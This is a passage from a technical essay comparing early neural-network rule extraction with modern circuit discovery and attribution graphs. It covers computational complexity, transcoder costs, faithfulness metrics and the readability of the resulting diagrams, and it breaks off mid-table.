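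Barez and colleagues describe attempts to make the language model itself sparse during training by limiting its active features, weights or attention. These attempts resemble rule-friendly cost functions more closely than the transcoder's penalty does. Craven's objection that special training avoids the problem applies directly to these attempts.

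## Is finding a circuit cheaper than searching for rules?

Finding a circuit takes much less computation than an exhaustive search for rules, even though the number of possible circuits is enormous. GPT-2 Small has roughly 32,000 edges between its components, and any subset of them could be the circuit for some behaviour, which gives about 2^32,000 candidates. ACDC needs only about 32,000 tests on the same model, one per edge, because it accepts a circuit that passes its test and doesn't look for the smallest one. Some of the 1990s rule extraction methods saved time in much the same way.

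### Counting the candidate rules

The table compares the number of candidate conjunctions in Craven's five-input example with the number for 57 inputs, one for each DNA position in the promoter problem. Each position holds one of four letters, so treating it as a yes/no input understates the count.

| Conjunctions to test | 5 inputs | 57 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All (3ⁿ) | 243 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| One direction per input (2ⁿ) | 32 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
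| At most four conditions | 211 | 6.6 million |
| At most four conditions, one direction per input | 31 | 430,000 |

With 57 inputs, a computer that tested a billion rules a second would need about 50 billion years to test the number of rules in the first row and about four and a half years for the number in the second. The smaller number applies only to single units. In a network with hidden units, an input may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, so a search for rules that link inputs directly to outputs generally has to cover the larger number.

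Testing the inputs with the largest weights first can save some work. In the five-input example, x1 has the largest weight, so if x1 alone can't switch the unit on, no other single input can, and the search can skip them. Craven cites a bound by Sethi and Yoo for searches that use this ordering. For 57 inputs, the bound is about a tenth of 2⁵⁷, which is still more than 10¹⁶ rules.

Limiting the number of conditions saves far more. With a limit of k, the number of candidates is

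Σᵢ C(n, i) × 2ⁱ  for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For a fixed k this grows only as a power of n, but it rises steeply with k. With 57 inputs, raising the limit from four conditions to ten takes the count from 6.6 million to about 5 × 10¹³.

The limit can also exclude every rule. All three rules in the five-input example have three conditions, so a search limited to two conditions would find none of them. A search limited to four would also miss all 15 rules for "exactly two of six".

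Limiting the search could also let in false rules. Saito and Nakano tested a candidate rule by switching on only the inputs it required to be true and checking that the network gave the expected answer. They then switched on the inputs it required to be false and checked that the network no longer gave that answer. Suppose the network outputs yes only when x1 is true and x2, x3 and x4 are all false. A search limited to two negative conditions may accept the rule "x1 is true, x2 and x3 are false", which fails if x4 is also true.

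Other methods restricted the form of the rule instead of its length. Craven reports that Alexander and Mozer's template method finds the best m-of-n expression for a unit by considering a number of templates proportional to n². For 57 inputs, that is on the order of 3,000 templates, compared with 10¹⁷ conjunctions. So in 1995 researchers could avoid an exponential search if they assumed that m-of-n rules suited the network and that its hidden units were meaningful.

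### What is provably hard

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no known method always finds one that fast, and most researchers believe no such method exists. For a co-NP-complete problem, a computer can check a counterexample in polynomial time, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples that fast. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

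*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early formal treatment of rule extraction. Extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, but learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard too, so the network isn't always what makes the task difficult.

Even checking a rule that somebody else has supplied can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule holds on every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This is true of simple conditions on single inputs and of m-of-n rules. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network:

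1. Take a formula made of many clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem.
2. Build a network whose inputs stand for the statements. Give it one hidden unit per clause, which reaches 1 only if the clause is satisfied.
3. Set the output so that it reaches 1 only if every clause unit does.
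4. Ask whether the rule "the output always stays below 1" holds. It does exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast rule-checker would also be a fast puzzle-solver.

The older methods sometimes failed to confirm true rules, a known weakness that Wurm's result makes more excusable. Gallant's method tested a rule by working out the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. It never accepted a false rule, but it sometimes failed to confirm a true one because it treated hidden units as independent. Suppose one hidden unit is on when x1 is true, another is on when x1 is false, and the output is on if either of them is. The output is then always on, but the method can't confirm this because it allows for both hidden units being off at once. Thrun's interval method is more powerful but makes the same assumption. If the standard beliefs about NP are right, Wurm's result means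 that any polynomial-time test that never accepts a false rule must sometimes fail to confirm a true one.

Hidden units make the problem hard. For a single unit, checking a rule only requires setting the other inputs to their least favourable values. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is, for a single unit and for a network with several layers, to explain one decision by finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees it whatever the other inputs are. Finding this set takes polynomial time for a single unit. For a network with several layers, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete, and even checking a proposed set is co-NP-complete.

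Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give the corresponding results for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They study multi-layer perceptrons and define a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the network's output when the rest of the network is removed. They ask each question both for given inputs and for all possible inputs.

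| Question | Given input or inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons with their activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
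| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Open |

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or if we accept a circuit that is only nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues show that, given the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a near-smallest circuit under any of the kinds of approximation they considered. The fourth question becomes manageable if the chosen set is small. With 10 neurons there are only 1,024 subsets to remove, however large the network.

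The last question in the table is easy because it requires only a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. The whole network is sufficient and an empty circuit normally isn't, so if we remove neurons one at a time, in any order, the output must change at some step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, but it may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

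They argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems. ACDC tries every edge, so in practice it removes far more than the definition of quasi-minimality requires. But testing one edge at a time can't guarantee a minimal circuit. Suppose two edges contribute +3 and −3 to the same sum. Deleting either one changes the output, so ACDC keeps both, although deleting them together would change nothing.

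### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All these results concern the worst case, showing that no fast method works on every network. The proofs rely on networks built to encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to predict text might be much easier to analyse. Programs that solve logic puzzles handle many practical cases reasonably well despite the same worst-case result, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete circuit questions into such puzzles. This isn't possible for the question about a small circuit that works on all inputs, which is in the harder class.

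They doubt that trained networks are easy in this sense. They note that existing methods often disagree with one another and that the resulting circuits often fail on inputs other than those used to find them. This suggests that good circuits are hard to find but doesn't establish it, because a quick method can also do badly on an easy problem.

The theorems also don't directly cover attribution graphs. They are about neurons in perceptrons, and they carry over to searches for neuron-level circuits in transformers because transformers contain MLPs, but the nodes of an attribution graph are features from a separately trained dictionary. It would be surprising if using features made the general problem easy, since a transcoder is itself a network with a layer of hidden units. In any case, pruning an attribution graph means sorting the features by estimated influence and keeping the top ones,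 rather than finding the smallest set that gives the output.

### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC's 32,000 tests are affordable for GPT-2 Small but would become expensive for a large model, since each test requires running the model again. Gradients offer a shortcut. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the effect of patching it is approximately

(a′ − a) × (∂score/∂a)

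where the derivative says how fast the score changes as the activation changes. One run on each prompt supplies all the values of a and a′. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, supplies all the derivatives. Three passes therefore give an estimate for every component, and the same method works for edges.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the model's response is curved. For example, if patching reduced a logistic unit's input sum from 5 to 0, its activation would fall from 0.99 to 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 5, with a slope of about 0.007, so the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.03. A researcher who relied on this estimate might discard a very important connection.

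Attribution graphs avoid this error because they freeze attention and normalisation, which makes every direct path between two features linear. A single backward pass from a target then gives its edges from every earlier feature, though these edges are exact only for the frozen model. If 1,000 features are active on a prompt, about 1,000 backward passes are enough to score what may be several hundred thousand pairs.

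### The cost of the dictionary

Finding a circuit this way requires a trained transcoder, and training it now takes most of the computing. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features. The best-documented example from outside the large companies is smaller. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and applies it to Llama-3.2-1B, an openly available model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers. The researchers used 65,536 features per layer, or about a million in total, and trained on 300 million tokens of web text, which took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They believe their software is the first open-source tool to train a cross-layer transcoder for a model of that size.

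The dictionary is much bigger than the model it explains. With L layers, F features in each and a residual stream of d numbers, the weights number approximately

encoders: L × F × d

decoders: (L(L + 1)/2) × F × d

Most of the weights are in the decoders because each feature writes to its own layer and every later one. For the Llama transcoder, L is 16, F is 65,536 and d is 2,048. This gives 2.1 billion encoder weights and 18.3 billion decoder weights, together more than fifteen times the number of parameters in the model itself. Separate transcoders for each layer would need about 4.3 billion weights, so getting shorter chains in the graph takes nearly five times as many. Doubling the number of layers would roughly quadruple the decoder weights even if F and d stayed the same.

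At two bytes per weight, 20.4 billion weights take up about 41 gigabytes, and training stores several more numbers for each weight. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Draye and colleagues split the dictionary of features among the processors. They also save computation by skipping inactive features. In the Llama run, the average number of active features had dropped below 100 a third of the way through training, so multiplying through the whole dictionary for each token was mostly unnecessary.

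Storage is another constraint. Saving the model's activations is faster than recalculating them whenever training needs them, but for the Llama run they would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression, which stores the numbers less precisely, reduced this to about 4 terabytes, and Draye and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They still list training cost and memory among the main limitations of cross-layer transcoders.

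After training, labelling the features requires another run of millions of tokens through the dictionary. The library can use a language model to write the labels, but people still have to read the graphs.

These are large amounts of computation, but they grow as powers of the model's dimensions, whereas the number of conjunctions grows exponentially. The same dictionary can also be used for any number of prompts, but a new model needs a new dictionary, just as a newly trained network in 1993 needed a new set of rules.

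### From a circuit to an algorithm

To explain how a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", a researcher has to describe a procedure as well as list the parts involved: find the first year, carry its last two digits forward, and favour larger numbers. This is close to writing a program that does what the network does. Doing that automatically is called program synthesis, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 possible instructions at each of 20 steps, there are about 10³⁴ programs. On this view, circuit discovery has only postponed the large search. The search looks manageable on tasks like Greater-Than because people already know a program for comparing years, but it could be much harder for a behaviour that nobody knows how to program.

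The best reply is that researchers have guidance when they search for a program. They start with a network that already performs the task, use gradients to find which of its parts matter on a prompt, and use feature labels to guess what each step is about. In the "DAG" example, Anthropic's researchers arrived at "take the first letter of each word, then combine them" by reading feature labels, without having to enumerate ways of making acronyms. This reply seems right about how much searching is needed, provided that the features have sensible labels.

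Researchers give up any general assurance that the circuit they find is the smallest or the only one. Some are trying to recover part of that assurance, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. For a method like ACDC, the problem arises whenever a model has a backup. Suppose two attention heads each carry the year forward, and either is enough alone. ACDC deletes the connection from whichever head it tests first, because the other head is sufficient, and then keeps the connection from the second. Reversing the order gives the other circuit. Both circuits are minimal and reproduce the behaviour, but a reader shown only one would wrongly expect the model to fail when the head in that circuit is switched off.

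## Does the replacement model behave like the original?

A replacement model can resemble the original in three ways. It can give the same output when it runs by itself on new prompts. It can give the same output on one particular prompt because researchers have added correction terms that force a match. Or it can reach the output by the same steps, so that a change made inside one model has the same effect inside the other. Ameisen and colleagues call this third property mechanistic faithfulness. Readers of an attribution graph need it most, because the graph is supposed to describe the original model's steps, but it is the hardest of the three to establish.

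### How often the outputs match

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on its own, without error terms, by comparing its most probable next token with the original's. They used their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model and random prompts from an open dataset similar to the model's training data. They kept only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, because obvious continuations would have made the test too easy. The two models agreed on 50% of the remaining prompts. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was lower for single-layer transcoders.

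The transcoder is much more accurate at any one layer than this result might suggest. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. But it was trained only on the original model's activations, and in the replacement model each layer after the first reads a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. If each of the transcoder's 17 layers independently had a 4% chance of spoiling the final answer, the chance that none of them did would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. Real errors aren't independent, but small errors at each layer are enough to produce a result like this.

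Errors also add up in image generators. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced 32 MLPs at once with transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. They generated images for 512 prompts and compared the lists of numbers from which the original and modified models decode their final pictures. The cosine similarity between the two models' lists averaged 0.784, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The new pictures kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The model's last 41 blocks ran unchanged, so a complete replacement would probably have caused larger differences.

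TREPAN's fidelity of 86% to 96% doesn't show that it imitated its networks better than a replacement model that matches half the time, because TREPAN's tasks had only a few possible answers. On such tasks, a stand-in could often agree with the network without having learned much. If a network outputs "no" for 90% of cases, a stand-in that always outputs "no" has a fidelity of 90%. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so always predicting the most common one would match it on a few percent of prompts at best.

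One common correction asks how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a stand-in has covered:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

With two equally common answers, chance is 50%, so a fidelity of 90% is 80% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If chance is 5%, a match rate of 50% is 47% of the way. This narrows the gap, but the two results still aren't comparable, because TREPAN's test sets still included the easy cases. Scoring a language model only on its top token can also count a tiny error as a complete failure. For example, if the original gives "sofa" a probability of 40% and "couch" 38%, a tiny error can reverse their order.

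### Copying the model or getting the answer right

The choice of prompts causes another problem, which a critic of rule extraction described two decades earlier. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, pointed out that researchers were judging extracted rules by two standards that can conflict:

fidelity = 1 − P(rules ≠ network)

accuracy = 1 − P(rules ≠ truth)

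Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, because a rule set can either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. If a network gets 90 of 100 cases right on a yes/no task, rules with perfect fidelity are also 90% accurate. Rules that correct half of the network's mistakes and otherwise match it are 95% accurate, but their fidelity drops to 95%. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. In his own earlier work, one configuration of an extraction algorithm gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse.

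He solved this by separating two goals. Someone who wants a readable system that predicts well is extracting rules *using* a neural network, and should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to know how a particular network works is extracting rules *for* it, and should ignore accuracy. In that case, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, because they can't be describing what it does.

A replacement model clearly serves the second goal. Nobody needs it to predict text, because the original does that better. Its training also fits this goal, since the training objective doesn't reward a transcoder for being right about the text where the original is wrong.

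The 50% test, however, doesn't separate the two goals. It used only prompts that the original got right, and on those prompts matching the original is the same as predicting the text correctly. An unrelated language model that predicted text well would also score well. Prompts that the original got wrong could distinguish a model that imitates it from one that is only good at predicting text, but the test excluded them. This exclusion could matter a lot. For instance, MofN's rules for splice junctions matched their network far less often on the examples the network got wrong.

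Zhou's version of fidelity also compares only outputs. He thought that rules meant to explain a network should replicate its behaviour as faithfully as possible, but even a perfect match wouldn't show that the rules describe what happens inside the network.

### An exact match that proves little

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original on the prompt it was built for. This implies little about how well the two match on other inputs, as the toy case below shows. The "MLP" squares its input, and three different transcoders approximate it. The recorded input is 3, so each transcoder has a fixed error term equal to 9 minus its output at 3.

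| Model | Output at the recorded input, 3 | Output if the input becomes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x² | 9 | 16 |
| Good transcoder: 6x − 8, error term −1 | 9 | 15 |
| Poor transcoder: 2x, error term 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Empty transcoder: 0, error term 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three match the original perfectly on the prompt. They differ only in how they respond to changes, and finding those differences requires an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away.

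The image model shows the same contrast with real transcoders. Mazur and colleagues' replacement reached a similarity of 0.784 without error terms. When they added the error terms, froze attention and normalisation, and substituted the result for the original at one of the four steps, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step, with the remaining differences due to rounding. The improvement came from the corrections, as the transcoders were no better than before.

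### Measuring what the features miss

The error nodes in a graph show how much the features leave out. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes hid nearly everything of interest. Someone scrambled the capitals and letters of a request to write malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text that the transcoder probably predicted the model's activity badly.

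Two scores summarise the problem for a whole graph. Both use the shares from the pruning calculation, in which the inputs to each node add up to 1. The completeness score takes the part of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages it over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter. It follows the influence on the output back to where it began, which must be either a prompt token or an error node, and counts only the part that began at a token. With B for the matrix of total influence over paths of every length, t for the output, and fᵥ for the error-free part of node v's input:

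completeness = Σᵥ Bₜᵥ fᵥ / Σᵥ Bₜᵥ

replacement = Σₑ Bₜₑ, summed over the prompt tokens e

The output counts as one of the nodes v, with a weight of 1. Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each of the three receiving nodes gets 10% of its input from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. With five receiving nodes, completeness would still be 0.9, but replacement would fall to 0.59.

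Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *Cross-Layer TopK* for Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available model with 36 layers. Their transcoder has about 1.2 million features. For each token, it pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 highest-scoring ones, so layers that are harder to imitate can have more. They scored it on 100 prompts and, like Ameisen and colleagues, kept only those where the model predicted the right token without being too sure of it. They also required the token to be rare and absent from the rest of the prompt. The average scores were 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. So about nine-tenths of the input to an important node comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, but almost two-fifths of the influence on the output starts in error nodes between the input and the output.

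A transcoder can raise these scores without describing the model any better, for example by having more active features. The JumpReLU transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for comparison had the worst reconstruction of the four designs they tested, leaving 32% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 27% for their own design. It still came second on both scores, which they attribute to its 452 active features per token.

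Another way to raise the replacement score is to shorten the paths. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of single-layer ones. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the single-layer ones had 0.37. Every step loses a little influence to error nodes, so the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths lose less in total. If the original model does take all the steps, some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from misdescribing that model.

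Freezing attention also inflates the scores, because influence that attention carries between tokens counts as explained even when the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Pruning lowers the scores, because whatever the researcher removes counts as error.

The errors can be larger for image models. Mazur and colleagues found that in graphs for image features, feature nodes accounted for 46% of the target's input and error nodes for 30%, though the 30% includes parts of the graph that their algorithm hadn't expanded before it stopped. In graphs for text features, feature nodes accounted for 84%.

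Bigger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. In the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, though they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, so the trend may not hold that far. The error also varies by layer. In a version of their transcoder with ten active features in every layer, unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and highest, at over 40%, in layers 15 to 19. These layers are in the middle of the model, where features tend to be more abstract.

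### The same answers by a different route

Even a transcoder with no error on the training data could be wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it could have learned a different function, and that the difference would only become apparent on unfamiliar inputs.

Because a cross-layer transcoder's features can write to several layers, it can easily match a model's outputs while missing a step in the computation. Suppose layer 1 of the original model copies a number x into the residual stream, and layer 2 reads that copy and writes 2x. A cross-layer transcoder can imitate both layers with one feature in layer 1 that writes x at layer 1 and 2x at layer 2. The outputs of both layers match on every input, but the attribution graph would show one step instead of two. If a researcher erases the copy between the layers, the original's second layer writes 0, while the transcoder's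 feature still writes 2x.

Something like this may be happening in trained transcoders. In the Qwen3-8B-Base transcoder, the last layer had an average of 0.90 active features per token, compared with 14.4 in layer 16. Zhuo and colleagues explain that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. They cite a 2026 post by Lange and colleagues, who observed that an early feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The transcoder therefore seems to get much of the last layer's output from earlier features, whereas the original model's last MLP computes it from what the residual stream contains at that point. This evidence is circumstantial, because Zhuo and colleagues measured reconstruction and graph scores but didn't test interventions.

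Ameisen and colleagues first tested the rankings that the graph implies. If a graph gives one feature a strong influence on another, switching off the first in the original model should noticeably change the second. They computed the influence between many pairs of features and compared it with the measured effect. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Influence over all paths also predicted how much a feature mattered to the final output, better than the direct edge to the output or the size of the activation did. So the graph is a decent guide to which features to look at.

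In their other, more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew with every layer, gradually in direction and much faster in size. The researchers call the effect on size "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect the cause is frozen normalisation, which prevents the local replacement model from damping a large disturbance as the original can.

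Larger dictionaries increased the errors in size, and there were signs that they slightly increased the errors in direction too, but they matched the original model's next token more often. A researcher who picked a transcoder by its output match could therefore choose one that responds less like the original. This is the best available evidence that matching a model's outputs doesn't guarantee matching its mechanisms, though it comes from one company's transcoders.

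### Recovering a known circuit

Another approach is to apply the method to a task whose mechanism is already partly known. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and reports a token accuracy of 59%. Its researchers started with one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". From its attribution graph, they selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the first year across about a hundred prompts and recorded which final years each feature promoted.

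Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that roughly do what the task requires, promoting years above the first year and suppressing years below it, so the boundary moves with the first year. Some of the transcoder's features looked broadly similar, but others worked differently. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the first year was, so it could favour 62 even when the first year was 90. Another contributed only when the first year was exactly 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, the opposite of what the task requires. Another feature unexpectedly promoted even years after odd ones. Its strongest examples in ordinary text came just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

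A hundred features that each handle one starting year could together give the same answers as a few neurons that compare numbers. The features would act as a lookup table, while the neurons would be closer to an algorithm, so they would probably fail on different inputs. If the transcoder uses a lookup table where the model compares numbers, the graph misdescribes the model.

Goodfire doesn't establish that this happened. Its researchers chose the features using a single prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien had combined many, and using more prompts might have given a cleaner picture. They measured each feature's direct contribution to the output, which leaves out any effect through later layers, and they didn't switch features on or off. The earlier circuit is also only a partial account of the model. At most, this shows that circuit tracing finds relevant parts of a known mechanism with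 little manual work, but doesn't produce a recognisable copy of it.

### Scores that depend on the test

Circuits built from the model's own components avoid some of these problems, but a researcher still has to check that the circuit is responsible for the behaviour. Researchers usually do this by keeping the circuit, replacing the activations of everything else, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The result depends on the replacement values. Suppose a score of 5 comes from 2 supplied by the circuit and 3 supplied by the rest of the model, and the rest supplies 2.5 on an average prompt. The circuit keeps 40% of the score if the researcher sets the rest to zero, but appears to keep 90% if they set it to its average.

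Miller and colleagues (2024), cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that existing faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes of this kind. ACDC's trials on compiled transformers fit that finding, since their success depended on the kind of replacement. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the replacement used. Fidelity was simpler to report in the 1990s because researchers could compare the rules' answers with the network's without disabling anything.

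### What interventions add

Intervening inside the model can support an explanation in a way that comparing outputs can't. In the image model, Mazur and colleagues found that graphs relied mostly on text features at the first step and mostly on image features by the last. If that is right, suppressing the text features for "cat" should matter only early on. They tested this on 12 prompts with three random starting points each, and annotators labeled the pictures without knowing which condition had produced them. Suppressing the features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

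A successful intervention can still be weak evidence for the graph. FLUX often generates a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared several ways of choosing those three. Choosing them from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82% of pictures, against 77% for choosing features that tended to be active along with the red one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Using the graph also ruined the object less often, in 14% of pictures against 22%, but that gap shrank to an insignificant 2.5 points when a vision-language model did the labelling. The experiment shows that these features affect colour, but only slightly supports the idea that the graph provides more information about them than a simple correlation does.

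Rule extraction research had no standard test of this kind. Zhou lists four criteria that researchers usually used to judge extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility (measured by counting rules and conditions). None of them involves changing anything inside the network. Such a test would be impossible for a black-box tree, because no part of the tree stands for any part of the network. But unit-by-unit rules do refer to real units, so researchers could have switched off a unit and checked whether the rules predicted the result.

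An arithmetic example shows what such a test can catch. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In its attribution graph, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. That fits the graph, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. A fidelity score would have missed this discrepancy because it only covers the undisturbed model.

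## Are the explanations small enough to read?

A complete attribution graph is far too large to read, and even a pruned one is usually too large to take in at once. People instead read a diagram with a handful of labelled boxes, which a researcher makes by picking features from the pruned graph and grouping them. These diagrams are small enough to read, but each step from the complete graph to the diagram discards information, and researchers have measured the loss at only some of the steps.

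### From millions of edges to a diagram

The table gives rough sizes for one output on one short prompt. The first three rows come from Ameisen and colleagues. The last is an average over 15 hand-annotated graphs, based on a count in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Active features | About 100 per token |
| Complete graph | Up to millions of edges |
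| Graph after default pruning | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges |
| Finished diagram | 34 features in about seven groups |

Attribution graphs have so many edges because an active feature can contribute to almost any later one. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so 20 tokens would have about 4,700 active features and up to 11 million pairs of them.

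Default pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. If six nodes had 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the influence, the first three would stay. Pruning both nodes and edges typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500, and the pruned graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour than the full graph.

Ameisen and colleagues took one graph, for a prompt ending in an unfinished acronym, and pruned it at four thresholds. Removed nodes count as errors in the completeness scores.

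| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Each gain in completeness requires more nodes than the one before. Going from 27 nodes to 55 takes about two nodes per percentage point of completeness, while going from 137 to 236 takes about 25. Much of the model's computation therefore seems to consist of many small contributions, and no threshold gives a graph that is both compact and nearly complete. Craven expected rules for hard problems to have the same limitation, but the pruning threshold does let users balance size against fidelity, as he had wanted.

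A pruned graph is still very large by the standards of the 1990s. The promoter rules that SUBSET extracted had 1,582 conditions and were meant to cover every input, while a graph with tens of thousands of edges covers only one output on one prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, because every condition in a rule has to hold, whereas edges have strengths and a reader can follow the strongest ones first. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for tracing edges this way. Cross-layer transcoders also help by shortening the paths. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

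### Grouping features by hand

Researchers use their judgement to turn the pruned graph into the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate.

In their diagram for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. It also includes features that respond to both Michael Jordan and something unrelated, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The grouping is reasonable for this prompt because all of these features help carry information about Jordan. But a reader who sees only the label wouldn't know that part of the supernode also responds to "synergy", and could make bad predictions about other prompts.

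The diagrams also leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as ones that mark the prompt as a maths problem, so Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a finished diagram explains. They acknowledge that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information. The scores for attribution graphs describe the large graph, not the small diagram that people read. This is a step back from the 1990s, when researchers computed fidelity for the same rules that they gave people to read.

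*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), the revised version of the 2025 paper on probe prompting, gives such scores for one diagram. The diagram explains how Gemma-2-2B, a small openly available model from Google, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The person who made it chose 21 features and grouped them into five supernodes. Its completeness score is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30, so it omits most of the route from prompt to output. The steps it shows (Dallas, then Texas, then Austin) are still easy to follow and probably correct.

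### Automating the grouping

Annotating a graph by hand takes an experienced researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues found simple clustering insufficient, and later projects tried other kinds of evidence about what a feature does.

Probe prompting tests each feature on new prompts:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
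2. The program records where in each probe a feature is most active.
3. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles. It may respond to one particular word, to a family of related words or to a relationship in general, or it may promote a word that is about to appear.
4. Features with the same role and the same name become a supernode.

The probes can correct a mistaken reading of a feature. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. Across the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", mostly just before "capital", and the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

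The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the program grouped 458 of them:

| | Human diagram | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
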